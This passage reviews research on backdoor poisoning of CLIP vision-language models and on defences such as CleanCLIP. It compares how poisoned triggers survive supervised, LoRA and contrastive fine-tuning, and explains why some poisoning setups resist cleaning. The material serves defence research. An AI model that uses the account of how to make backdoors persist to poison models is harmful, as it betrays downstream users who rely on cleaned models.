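The downstream tests in BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ kept the encoder frozen, so they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning of the encoder removes the backdoor. BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024) describes its test as a special case of fine-tuning, but it was a linear probe on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack scored 99.14% in it. The "FT" column in the paper's results refers to contrastive fine-tuning.

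These two attacks would suit a proper test. They still work with a new classifier, so a fall in their ASR after supervised fine-tuning would have to come from changes to the encoder.

The closest recent evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who fine-tuned every layer of several backdoored encoders on clean labelled data. One was a CLIP ViT-B/16 that had already had supervised training on ImageNet. The attacker planted the backdoor using RESISC, a set of aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as the target. The victim then fine-tuned the model on UC Merced, another aerial set with a parking-lot class.

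The table gives the flip rate, the stricter version of ASR. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without captions. FAB, Hibernated and Latent are older attacks, and Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide to survive fine-tuning.

| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.27% | 17.93% | 5.29% |
| Hibernated | 0.02% | 12.33% | 3.38% |
| Latent | 0.62% | 0.14% | 0.87% |
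| Poison-then-Hide | 48.91% | 87.46% | 39.74% |

A low attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning doesn't always show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor. When the victim fine-tuned CLIP on RESISC itself, the Latent attack's ASR was about 2% before and after, so the attack had never worked there. FAB is more informative because it did work on CLIP before fine-tuning on RESISC, and its ASR then fell by 97.9 percentage points. On the ResNet-50, FAB's ASR fell from 97.25% to 22.40%.

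Full fine-tuning can therefore remove a strong backdoor from a capable CLIP transformer, at least when the attacker has not prepared well for it. Jin and colleagues think CLIP's representations probably shift more during fine-tuning than the ResNet-50's, which would fit the forgetting explanation. Poison-then-Hide succeeded on the same encoder, so removal is not guaranteed, although its results varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 points either side of 48.91%.

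Whether a backdoor survived fine-tuning also depended on the trigger pattern. On the ResNet-50, Jin and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by fixed patterns of random noise and sine waves. These could reach a high ASR during poisoning, but fine-tuning on clean RESISC images largely erased them, while the backdoor with the optimised trigger survived. This agrees with the 2023 results for Blended noise. However, Jin and colleagues planted all their backdoors through supervised training with class labels, and the association between a trigger and a caption may not be as fragile.

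### Low-rank and partial fine-tuning

Many users train only a small part of a large model to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a trainable correction:

$$
W'=W+BA
$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a correction of rank 8, they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$. Fine-tuning can still change the model's behaviour, but only along a few directions in each layer, which leaves less room for drift that might disrupt a backdoor. Removing the correction restores the original poisoned encoder exactly.

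Jin and colleagues tested LoRA once, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that carried their Poison-then-Hide backdoor. They adapted it to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by training 2.54% of the parameters. Afterwards, the attack success rate (ASR) was 54.98% and clean accuracy was 96.21%. In a related test with full fine-tuning, the ASR was 54.10%, so LoRA made no obvious difference, though the two tests may not have used the same target digit. Because this attack was designed to survive full fine-tuning, a simple patch backdoor, which full fine-tuning tends to erase, would better test whether LoRA leaves more of a backdoor behind. The arXiv search found no such test on CLIP.

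Another way to save effort is to freeze the early layers and train the later ones. The Latent attack hides the backdoor in layers that the attacker assumes the victim will freeze. Jin and colleagues cite a result from the original 2019 work on ordinary classifiers, where the attack's ASR dropped from 99% to 0% once the victim trained all the layers.

A backdoor from poisoned captions might behave differently, because the attacker doesn't choose which layers it ends up in. According to the work on individual components, patch triggers in CLIP transformers mainly affect attention heads in the last layer. Training only the final layers could be enough to disrupt a patch backdoor, while an overlay trigger that affects several late layers might require training more of them. Nobody appears to have tested this for either kind of trigger.

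### What if the new task has no bananas?

The 50,000 photographs in the 2023 experiment included 50 of bananas, the target class, and even the smallest run had five. Fine-tuning therefore gave the model new examples of bananas, and the classifier could learn to reserve "banana" for images that look like these. A company that adapts CLIP to read house numbers would have no banana photographs, so its training would not directly counter the backdoor's association with "banana".

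The finished reader can't answer "banana", so to measure ASR the company would have to pair the fine-tuned encoder with the original text encoder again. It would also need to compare the reader's error rate on triggered house numbers with that of a reader built on a clean encoder and fine-tuned the same way. The arXiv search found neither measurement for a fine-tuned CLIP encoder.

Jin and colleagues tested a case in which the target class was present in the fine-tuning data but looked different. They used photographs of house numbers to plant a backdoor targeting the digit 2 in ResNet-18 models. The flip rate was 45.22% after the victim fine-tuned on house numbers, but 0.04% after fine-tuning on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where clean accuracy was 99.39%.

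Most of the fall in the flip rate happened without any training on handwriting, so it is weaker evidence for forgetting than it looks. In models fine-tuned on house numbers, the flip rate on handwritten digits was already only 1.07%. The trigger hardly worked on handwritten digits, whichever digits the victim had used for fine-tuning.

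## Does contrastive fine-tuning on clean pairs remove it?

Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss on clean image-caption pairs leaves the backdoor almost intact in models trained from scratch on poisoned data. CleanCLIP, which adds image-image and text-text losses, cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to roughly 10% or less for the standard triggers on a ResNet-50. It is much less effective on vision transformers, on models whose pretraining already included such losses, and when a few poisoned pairs remain in the cleaning data.

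### Plain contrastive fine-tuning

Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the ResNet-50 models from their supervised experiment, which they had trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. They fine-tuned both encoders for ten passes over 100,000 clean CC3M pairs, with a batch size of 64. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first 50 updates and then declined.

The table gives the ASR for each trigger, with zero-shot clean accuracy in brackets. The last two columns show results for the losses that CleanCLIP adds, first alone and then combined with CLIP's original loss.

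| Trigger | Before fine-tuning | CLIP's loss | Added losses only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% (19.06%) | 99.8% (18.49%) | 0.9% (13.05%) | 10.46% (18.10%) |
| Blended | 99.45% (18.33%) | 99.0% (17.83%) | 0.5% (11.09%) | 9.8% (18.14%) |
| WaNet | 99.17% (18.83%) | 98.0% (17.87%) | 0.02% (12.79%) | 0.1% (18.69%) |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% (19.33%) | 70.12% (18.43%) | 0.9% (13.43%) | 11.08% (18.99%) |

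Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone lowered the ASR by less than 1.2 percentage points for the first three triggers and by 13 points for the label-consistent backdoor. That backdoor was weaker to begin with, so more of its triggered images may have scored almost as high for another class as for "banana", and a small change in the encoder could change their predicted class.

Raising the very low learning rate may not be enough to solve the problem. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tried a range of learning rates on ResNet-50 models that they had trained from scratch on poisoned data. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone lowered the ASR only when accuracy also dropped significantly.

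### Why don't clean pairs overwrite the link?

The gradient of CLIP's loss explains most of this. In the half of the loss that compares each image with all the captions in the batch, the gradient for image embedding $I_j$ is, up to a constant,

$$
\nabla_{I_j}\mathcal{L}\;\propto\;-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(T_j-\sum_{k}p_{jk}\,T_k\Big),\qquad p_{jk}=\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(\langle I_j,T_m\rangle/\tau)}
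$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the probability that the model gives caption $k$ for image $j$. A training step therefore moves the image towards its own caption and away from the captions that the model confuses with it. The other half of the loss adds a term of the same kind.

All the images and captions in this formula come from the clean batch, so the loss is the same whether the model would match a triggered dog image with a banana caption or a dog caption. To contradict the backdoor, the batch would need a triggered dog image with a true caption, and clean data contain no such pair.

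The gradient is also small for pairs that the model already matches well. The probabilities sum to 1, so the bracket equals $\sum_{k\neq j}p_{jk}(T_j-T_k)$, which approaches zero as the correct caption's probability approaches 1. At a temperature of 0.01, the correct caption gets 99.7% of the probability if its cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than that of each of the other 63 captions in the batch. Bansal and colleagues describe their clean pairs as 3.3% of the pretraining data, so the model had probably already seen each one 64 times. However, AdamW rescales its updates, so small gradients don't make the steps proportionally smaller.

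The third reason concerns the weights. Suppose that one unit in the image encoder detects the trigger and has the output $a(x)$ for image $x$. If $g_j$ is the gradient reaching the next layer from image $j$, the gradient for the unit's outgoing weights is

$$
\sum_j a(x_j)\,g_j
$$

If the unit's output is zero for every clean image, this sum is zero too. In a ResNet, such a unit also passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so both the detector and its connection to the banana captions stay in place. AdamW's weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, but at a typical setting of 0.1, a weight with no gradient would lose less than 1% of its size over the whole run.

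Real networks use the same weights to process the trigger and ordinary photographs, so fine-tuning on clean pairs could make the model forget the trigger by accident, but here it hardly did. Bansal and colleagues report in their workshop slides that the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy fell only from 1.62 to 1.58.

### What CleanCLIP adds

CleanCLIP gives the model a second task. For each image and caption in the batch, it makes an altered copy and trains each encoder to match the original with its copy:

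$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

The first sum involves only images. Here $\tilde I_j$ is the embedding of a distorted copy of image $j$, made with AutoAugment, a standard set of operations such as rotating, shearing and recolouring. The sum contributes little to the loss when each image's embedding is close to that of its own distorted copy and far from those of the other images' copies.

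The second sum does the same for captions. EDA, a simple text-editing method, makes the copies by changing words, for instance replacing "sunglasses" with "shades". This kind of training is called self-supervised because it doesn't need human labels. CleanCLIP minimizes $\lambda_1$ times CLIP's own loss plus $\lambda_2$ times the self-supervised loss, and both weights are 1 by default.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the backdoor depends on a false link between images and text, so training each encoder separately can break it. The image-only loss doesn't use captions, so only an image's content determines where its embedding should go. An encoder that put all triggered images in one place regardless of content would do badly on this loss.

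But this explanation is incomplete, because the model never sees triggered images during cleaning. A detector that stayed at zero for all clean images and their distorted copies would receive no gradient from the added losses either.

Part of the explanation may also be that matching distorted copies is a new task for a model pretrained with CLIP's loss alone. The loss on this task starts high, so fine-tuning may change the encoder far more than further caption matching does.

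The distortions might also activate the trigger detector. Rotating or shearing an image resamples its pixels, which can leave artefacts like those of WaNet's warping. The image-only loss would then directly train the encoder to ignore these artefacts, which would fit the ASR of 0.1% for WaNet. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues tested this by changing the distortions one at a time.

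### What each loss contributes

With the added losses alone, the ASR fell below 1% for all four triggers, but clean accuracy fell to 11–13%. Nothing in these losses keeps images aligned with their captions, so the two encoders drift apart. This drift could explain part of the fall in ASR, but probably not all of it. The models kept 60–70% of their original clean accuracy and almost none of the backdoor, so the link between trigger and target was much more fragile than the ordinary links between images and words.

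Combining the losses kept accuracy within about one percentage point of its starting value, but part of the backdoor came back. BadNet's ASR was 10.46%, so the model still labelled about 5,200 of the 49,950 triggered photographs "banana". That is a big improvement, but an attacker who can try a dozen photographs would probably still succeed with at least one.

Giving the added losses more weight lowers the ASR. Bansal and colleagues raised that weight, $\lambda_2$, from 0.5 to 8 in steps, with the weight on CLIP's loss, $\lambda_1$, fixed at 1. The ASR for the Blended trigger fell at each step, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With $\lambda_2$ at 8, the ASR for BadNet was 7.7%. CLIP's loss therefore seems to keep the encoders aligned even when its share of the total is relatively small.

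CleanCLIP also reduced the average distance between the image embeddings of a photograph and its copy with the Blended trigger to 0.57, an angle of about 44 degrees. In a model that was never poisoned, the distance was 0.4. Supervised fine-tuning had left a larger distance, 0.71, but an ASR of 0%, so distance is a poor guide to ASR when the classifiers differ.

After cleaning, the triggered images were also only 0.5 away from real photographs of bananas, down from 1.5, which is puzzling because it puts them slightly closer to bananas than to their own originals. The two distances may not be comparable, since the distance to bananas could be between group averages. It is also hard to tell how close 0.5 is without knowing the typical distance between unrelated photographs in the cleaned model.

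CleanCLIP lowered the linear probe's attack success rate on the BadNet-poisoned encoder from 89.81% to 3.73%, with no loss of clean accuracy. This suggests that the embeddings of triggered images did not simply cluster with those of banana images.

### The same losses during poisoned pretraining

Adding self-supervision during pretraining did not prevent backdoors from forming. When Bansal and colleagues pretrained on the poisoned data with CleanCLIP's full loss, the ASR was still 90.72% for BadNet, 99.16% for Blended and 88.42% for WaNet.

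In pretraining, each pass over the data includes the poisoned pairs, which reinforce the link between trigger and target that the added losses might weaken. A distorted copy of a triggered image also usually still contains the trigger, so the encoder can use the trigger to match the two images. Neither effect occurs in fine-tuning on clean data, because it contains no poisoned pairs or triggered images.

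The label-consistent attack was the exception, with an ASR of 0.01%. Its poisoned images show actual bananas, so a model with better visual features may be able to match them with their captions without the trigger. But Verma and colleagues got 88.01% for the same kind of attack and loss when they trained on six million pairs, twice as many as in the first study. The extra data may matter, but neither study isolates the cause, so it would be unwise to rely on the 0.01%.

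### How much clean data, and from where?

Bansal and colleagues also varied the amount and source of the clean data. The first three columns below use CC3M pairs and the default settings. The last two use 100,000 pairs from COCO or SBU Captions, another collection of captioned photographs.

| ASR after CleanCLIP | 10,000 CC3M | 50,000 CC3M | 100,000 CC3M | 100,000 COCO | 100,000 SBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
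| BadNet | 53.00% | 50.32% | 10.46% | 29.31% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 5.9% | 1.74% | 7.2% | 0% | 19.74% |
| WaNet | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3.79% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 27.52% | 20.28% | 11.08% | 5.96% | 0.04% |

The two patch triggers took the most data to remove. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs, half of the images with the BadNet trigger still received the target label, while WaNet had almost stopped working. Bansal and colleagues conclude that patches, although easy for people to spot, are harder to remove from the model than triggers spread over the whole image.

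Each run made ten passes over its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps. The three CC3M runs had about 1,600, 7,800 and 15,600 updates, so the table doesn't show whether the model needs more varied pairs or just more steps. For BadNet, nearly all the improvement came between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, but each figure comes from one run, so the sharp drop could be partly chance. The Blended results are another reason for caution, because 100,000 pairs did worse than 10,000, and the 7.2% here appears as 9.8% in the main results for what seems to be the same experiment.

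Fine-tuning on COCO removed the Blended backdoor completely but left BadNet with a 29.31% attack success rate, while fine-tuning on SBU did almost the reverse. A user who doesn't know the trigger therefore could not tell which dataset to choose.

These two columns do not isolate the effect of the data source, because the settings changed as well. Bansal and colleagues used a loss weight of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0005 because these settings gave the best results. That learning rate is 50 times their default and equal to the peak rate in pretraining. Clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%, which they attribute to the difference between the datasets, but the high learning rate may have contributed.

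### Retests on other models

Verma and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough retest. They trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on CC3M and on six million pairs from CC12M, with BadNet triggers in 0.05% of the pairs. They pretrained half of the models with CLIP's loss alone and the other half with the self-supervised losses as well. All had an ASR of at least 99%.

They then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs for 20 passes, trying at least a dozen learning rates on each model and testing it after every pass. They counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or lower. The table gives the highest accuracy among the clean models.

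| Pretraining data | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before | Best accuracy with ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | CLIP's | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| CC3M | CLIP's and self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP's | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP's and self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% |

CleanCLIP's main result holds up for models pretrained with CLIP's loss alone, and tuning can improve on the 10.46% reported in 2023. Verma and colleagues used the trigger to find the best run, which a real defender couldn't do. This matters less for models pretrained with CLIP's loss, because in the three runs they show in full, the ASR fell smoothly and accuracy stayed high, so a defender could use the final model.

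In models pretrained with a self-supervised loss added to CLIP's own, longer cleaning sometimes lowered accuracy and raised the ASR again, so a defender wouldn't know when to stop. Verma and colleagues therefore recommend pretraining with CLIP's loss alone, even though this may lower accuracy. SLIP, a well-known variant of CLIP, adds a self-supervised loss for images because it improves accuracy.

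One possible reason for the failure is that these models have already learned the task that CleanCLIP adds, so training on it again changes them little. To test this, Verma and colleagues added another task to the cleaning. They sorted the images into 1,000 classes, using either SigLIP (a strong image-text model) or automatic clustering, and trained the image encoder to predict the class. This still did not remove the backdoor without hurting accuracy. They conclude that self-supervised pretraining makes the backdoor harder to remove. But the two groups of models also differed in batch size (256 and 128), so the pretraining loss may not be the only cause.

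The SigLIP version trained the encoder on class labels and then tested the model zero-shot, so its failure to remove the backdoor suggests that supervised fine-tuning does not reliably break the link between the trigger and the banana sentence. This evidence is indirect, because CleanCLIP's losses were active at the same time and the backdoor was especially hard to remove.

Several other remedies failed on the models with self-supervised pretraining:

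- doubling the clean data to 200,000 pairs
- cleaning for up to 100 passes
- giving the self-supervised losses up to eight times the weight
- penalising large weights heavily
- shrinking all the weights and adding noise to them before cleaning

CleanCLIP was also less effective on vision transformers, even after pretraining with CLIP's loss alone. A model poisoned from scratch with six million pairs lost 30% of its original accuracy when CleanCLIP lowered the ASR to 5%. With self-supervised pretraining, the loss was 41%. CleanCLIP's good results on models poisoned from scratch therefore apply mainly to ResNet-50.

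### What if the clean data are not quite clean?

Cleaning was less effective when just five of the 100,000 pairs used for it were poisoned. Verma and colleagues found that models pretrained with CLIP's loss then still had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 30% to 50% if they kept their original accuracy. With self-supervised pretraining, no cleaned CC3M model had an ASR below 90%.

Over 20 passes, the model saw these pairs only 100 times in total, compared with about 96,000 times in pretraining (1,500 pairs over 64 passes). This agrees with the gradient argument that clean pairs affect the trigger's link to the target only indirectly, while each poisoned pair strengthens it directly.

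Finding clean pairs is also a practical problem, because defenders may collect them from the same web as the original training data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about ten poisoned ones. A defender would have to check the sample carefully, though this is easier for 100,000 pairs than for millions.

### Where newer results disagree

For patch triggers, newer results are close to the original one. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) used CleanCLIP's training settings but selected the clean pairs differently. It compared the objects the poisoned model reported in an image with those a segmentation model found there. The mismatches were used to identify the trigger and the affected labels, and more clean pairs with those labels were then included.

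On a ResNet-50 poisoned from scratch with CC3M, this lowered BadNet's ASR from 99.94% to 9.70%, compared with the 10.60% they list for CleanCLIP. They probably took the CleanCLIP figures from the 2023 paper, since the two sets are almost identical even though their target was "umbrella" and the earlier paper's was "banana". The small difference is therefore weak evidence that selecting the pairs helps.

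The WaNet results differ much more. Hossain and colleagues lowered its ASR from 94.17% to 12.30%, while Bansal and colleagues had reached 0.1%. Hossain and colleagues' selection method looks for a trigger in one region of the image, which suits patches better than a warp of the whole image, but this hardly explains why they did worse than ordinary CleanCLIP. The two studies may have warped images differently. If Bansal and colleagues' models had learned only pixel artefacts, CleanCLIP's distortions could easily overwrite them, while a model that had learned the warp itself might be harder to clean.

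Results for backdoors planted in an already trained CLIP model also differ from the 2023 results. In tests by Liang and colleagues, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 14.24% for WaNet. Plain fine-tuning, which had almost no effect in 2023, reduced the ASR to 32.45% for WaNet and 64.52% for BadNet.

Such comparisons can also differ in how much clean data they use. *GARD* (2026), which proposes another defence, gives both plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP 500,000 clean pairs, five times as many as in the original experiments. A lower ASR in a newer comparison may therefore reflect longer training as well as a different kind of backdoor.

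## Does it matter how the backdoor was planted?

How the backdoor was planted probably matters, most clearly when a defender fine-tunes the model on clean pairs with CLIP's own loss. This fine-tuning hardly weakens a backdoor learned during pretraining. In OpenAI's model, which was poisoned after pretraining, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) by between a third and two-thirds for the BadNet, Blended and WaNet triggers. CleanCLIP weakens both kinds of backdoor, but those planted after pretraining remained somewhat stronger. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the planting method may not be the only cause.

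Most of the later evidence comes from checkpoint poisoning because pretraining is expensive. Singh and colleagues cite this cost as their reason for studying how to clean already poisoned models.

But a defence that works against checkpoint poisoning may not work against an attacker who posts false captions and waits for someone else to train on them.

### CleanCLIP on OpenAI's model

Bansal and colleagues tried both routes in 2023 with the BadNet patch, and Liang and colleagues repeated the checkpoint version in 2026. All three models in the table have a ResNet-50 image encoder. The first two columns come from the 2023 study.

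| | From scratch (2023) | Checkpoint (2023) | Checkpoint (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 1,500 of 3 million | 1,500 of 500,000 | 1,500 of 500,000 |
| Passes over the poisoned data | 64 | 5 | 10 |
| Learning rate while poisoning | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Clean accuracy before cleaning | 19.06% | 58.4% | 58.67% |
| Clean pairs used for cleaning | 100,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
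| Learning rate while cleaning | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000045 |
| ASR before cleaning | 99.94% | 94.6% | 97.00% |
| ASR after CleanCLIP | 10.46% | 17% | 17.13% |
| Clean accuracy after CleanCLIP | 18.10% | 57% | 53.72% |

CleanCLIP left more of the backdoor in OpenAI's model than in the model poisoned from scratch, even though the 2023 run on OpenAI's model used two and a half times as much clean data. But that run's learning rate was only a tenth as high, which could explain the smaller effect. The 2026 run used a higher learning rate and less data, and it reached almost the same ASR but lost more accuracy.

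### Plain fine-tuning does much more to a checkpoint backdoor

Liang and colleagues also report a baseline called "FT", which they describe as updating both encoders on 100,000 clean pairs with no added regularisation. They do not name the loss, but FT is almost certainly plain contrastive fine-tuning, because they say CleanCLIP uses the same settings and adds image-image and text-text losses to "the original cross-modal InfoNCE loss", which is CLIP's own. The FT results therefore belong with the 2023 results for the same loss.

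| Trigger | From scratch: before | After CLIP's loss | Checkpoint: before | After CLIP's loss | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 99.8% | 97.00% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 99.0% | 99.62% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 98.0% | 98.37% | 32.45% | 14.24% |

Both studies trained on 100,000 clean pairs for ten passes, with batches of 64 and the AdamW optimiser. The 2026 study removed far more of the backdoor even though its learning rate was less than half as high, so stronger training can't explain the difference.

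The amount of training behind each backdoor may explain it better. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most updates, so the number of updates times the learning rate gives a crude limit on how far training can carry a weight:

$$
D \approx (\text{number of updates}) \times (\text{peak learning rate})
$$

In the 2026 study, poisoning took about 39,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, so $D$ is about 0.04. Cleaning took about 15,600 updates at 0.0000045, so $D$ is about 0.07. The cleaning run could therefore move the weights nearly twice as far as the poisoning run.

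For the model poisoned from scratch, pretraining took about 1.5 million updates at a learning rate of up to 0.0005, so $D$ is 750. For cleaning, $D$ is 0.16, about 1/4,800 as large. These figures ignore changes in the learning rate during a run and the fact that weights rarely move in a straight line. Even so, the contrast is large enough that a checkpoint backdoor should be easier to undo by accident.

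OpenAI's model had probably also been trained less on the clean pairs. The model trained from scratch had already been through its 100,000 clean pairs about 64 times, and pairs repeated that often produce small gradients. OpenAI's model had made at most a few passes over CC3M pairs during the poisoning, in addition to any included in its original training. Fine-tuning did reduce its accuracy more. Under FT, an unpoisoned copy fell from 59.69% to 55.38%, a relative loss of 7%, compared with 3% to 5% for the models poisoned from scratch.

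ASR before cleaning gives little warning of any of this. For a triggered image $x$ with embedding $I_x$, define the margin

$$
m(x)=\langle I_x,T_{\text{banana}}\rangle-\max_{c\neq\text{banana}}\langle I_x,T_c\rangle
$$

where $T_c$ is the embedding of the sentence for class $c$. ASR is the share of triggered images with a positive margin, whatever its size. A backdoor that wins every comparison narrowly and one that wins them all easily both score close to 100%, but a small change to the encoder could erase only the first. Neither study reports margins.

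Two more triggers in the 2026 study show that the starting ASR is a poor predictor of the ASR after FT. SIG, which lays sine-wave stripes over the image, started lower than WaNet at 89.48% but kept 80.38% after FT, much more than WaNet did. SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, fell from 50.28% to 3.80%. CleanCLIP left 30.89% for SIG and 4.10% for SSBA, so its extra losses did not reduce SSBA's ASR any further than FT alone.

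The linear probe results also suggest that the backdoor in OpenAI's model is shallower, because the patch kept working under an ImageNet probe only when the model had learned it while training from scratch. Light poisoning may move triggered images just far enough to match the banana sentence while leaving the rest of the encoder mostly unchanged.

So the fine-tuning results for OpenAI's model should not reassure someone who suspects that a model's pretraining data included poisoned image-text pairs from the web. The 2023 experiments are closer to that situation.

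### Defences applied while the poison goes in

With RoCLIP, the training method that sometimes swaps an image's caption for a similar one, ASR was also much lower in models trained from scratch than in a pretrained model poisoned later. The patch trigger's ASR was 0.1% when Huang and colleagues trained models from scratch with RoCLIP in 2025, but 91.06% when Liang and colleagues used it while poisoning OpenAI's model. The corresponding figures were 51.4% and 88.81% for Blended, and 13.4% and 63.46% for WaNet.

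RoCLIP leaves some training passes unaltered. OpenAI's model can already represent most images and captions well, so it may need very few unaltered poisoned pairs to learn one new association. A model that starts from random weights has to learn how to represent images and captions at the same time. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different learning rates, 0.001 and 0.000001, and different triggers of each type.

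SafeCLIP, which applies CLIP's loss only to pairs that seem safe, brought the ASR of all three triggers to 0.11% or less on OpenAI's model. But even without any poison, it cut clean accuracy from 59.69% to 20.94%. In the from-scratch experiments, the models had much less existing knowledge to lose, so a defence designed for pretraining can look safer and less damaging to accuracy there than it would on a finished model.

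### More poison leaves more behind

The poisoning rate may explain part of the difference in the CleanCLIP results. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained five BadNet models from scratch, varying either the number of poisoned pairs or the size of the pretraining set, and cleaned each with 100,000 pairs.

| Poisoned pairs | Pretraining pairs | Poisoning rate | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
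| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 2.38% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 3.66% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 10.91% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 24.66% |

All five models had an ASR above 95% before cleaning, so again the differences between them became clear only after cleaning. From the first row to the last, the poisoning rate rises 120-fold and the remaining ASR about tenfold.

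The last two rows may exaggerate the trend because they may use a lower weight on the self-supervised losses than the first three. The paper first implies a weight of 8 for all five rows, but then gives a weight of 1 for the last two and reports that raising it to 8 lowers the 24.66% to 14%. The fair comparisons between 500,000 and three million pairs are therefore 24.66% against 10.46% at a weight of 1, and 14% against 7.7% at a weight of 8. At either weight, the smaller dataset leaves roughly twice as much of the backdoor.

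Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the poisoning rate. A poisoned pair appears about once every three batches in the smallest dataset and once every 16 in the largest, so the model trained on the smallest has less time to forget the trigger between appearances. That model also gets only a sixth as many updates, which makes it a weaker encoder. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, and each row is a single model.

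The poisoning runs on OpenAI's model also had 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. CleanCLIP left 17% there, between the 14% and 24.66% for the from-scratch model with the same poisoning rate. Checkpoint backdoors may therefore be no harder for CleanCLIP to remove, and the 10.46% may look better mainly because the poison was more dilute. Even at the same poisoning rate, though, the setups differed in other ways. OpenAI's model had first learned from 400 million other pairs, and its learning rates were much lower.

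### One study that used both routes

Verma and colleagues poisoned models by both routes at the same rate, with 3,000 BadNet pairs in a training set of six million pairs. For the checkpoint route, they trained OpenAI's model on this set at a learning rate of 0.0000005. For each route, they trained one model with CLIP's loss alone and one that added the self-supervised image-image and text-text losses.

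The last column shows how much accuracy changed, relative to its starting value, in the best model that CleanCLIP brought to an ASR of 5% or less.

| Route | Loss while poisoning | ASR before | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | CLIP's | over 99% | 23.76% | 1% gain |
| Checkpoint | CLIP's | 99% | about 60% | 17% loss |
| From scratch | CLIP's and self-supervised | over 99% | 23.86% | 45% loss |
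| Checkpoint | CLIP's and self-supervised | 90% | about 60% | 33% loss |

The checkpoint backdoor was harder to remove when using CLIP's loss alone, but the backdoor learned from scratch was harder to remove with the self-supervised losses. These results don't support a general rule about which route makes a backdoor harder to remove.

A 17% loss also overstates how much accuracy is lost because of the backdoor, since cleaning a strong model on a small set of web pairs lowers its accuracy even if it has no backdoor. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, CleanCLIP lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned copy of OpenAI's model from 59.69% to 55.44%, a relative loss of 7%. A model trained from scratch on similar web data has less general ability to lose. Even after a 17% loss, the checkpoint model would still classify about half of ImageNet correctly, twice as much as the model trained from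 scratch.

The comparison is not controlled. The starting accuracies differ by a factor of two and a half, and the learning rates during poisoning differ by a factor of 2,000. The paper gives 64 passes as its general training length but does not specify whether the checkpoint runs were that long.

### Why do self-supervised losses make the backdoor harder to remove?

The comparison between losses is better controlled than the one between routes. Verma and colleagues chose from-scratch models for their similar clean accuracies, so clean accuracy can't explain the gap between a 1% gain and a 45% drop. The label-consistent attack showed a smaller gap in the same direction, from a 10% gain with CLIP's loss alone to a 16% drop with the extra losses.

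OpenAI trained the original checkpoint without self-supervised losses, so the checkpoint models used them only during poisoning. Even so, these losses raised the accuracy lost in cleaning from 17% to 33%, although the backdoor started with a lower ASR. The problem therefore doesn't require a model that has learned all its features with self-supervision.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the losses embed the poison more strongly, but they do not explain how this comes about.

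The image-image loss may directly reward the encoder for detecting the trigger, since this can help it match a triggered image with its distorted copy. With a poisoning rate of 0.05% and batches of 128, a triggered image is the only one in its batch with the trigger about 94% of the time, so the patch alone would usually be enough to find the right copy.

An encoder trained this way would learn to recognise the patch after rotation, shearing and recolouring. CleanCLIP later applies similar distortions to clean images. Because the encoder's patch detector has already adapted to these distortions, it may respond less to the artefacts they create, so cleaning would change it less. Repeating the poisoning with distortions that always remove the patch would test this explanation. If it is right, the backdoor should become easier to clean.

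### No controlled comparison of the two routes

A search found no study that planted the same backdoor by both routes in otherwise matched models. An experimenter could do this without OpenAI's model by pretraining two models on CC3M, one with poisoned pairs throughout and one without. They could then poison the second until its ASR matched the first's, and clean both with the same pairs and settings. The two models would have similar accuracy, and the cleaning data would be equally familiar to both. No published pair of results meets both conditions. Measuring the margins before cleaning would also show whether checkpoint poisoning produces a shallower backdoor.

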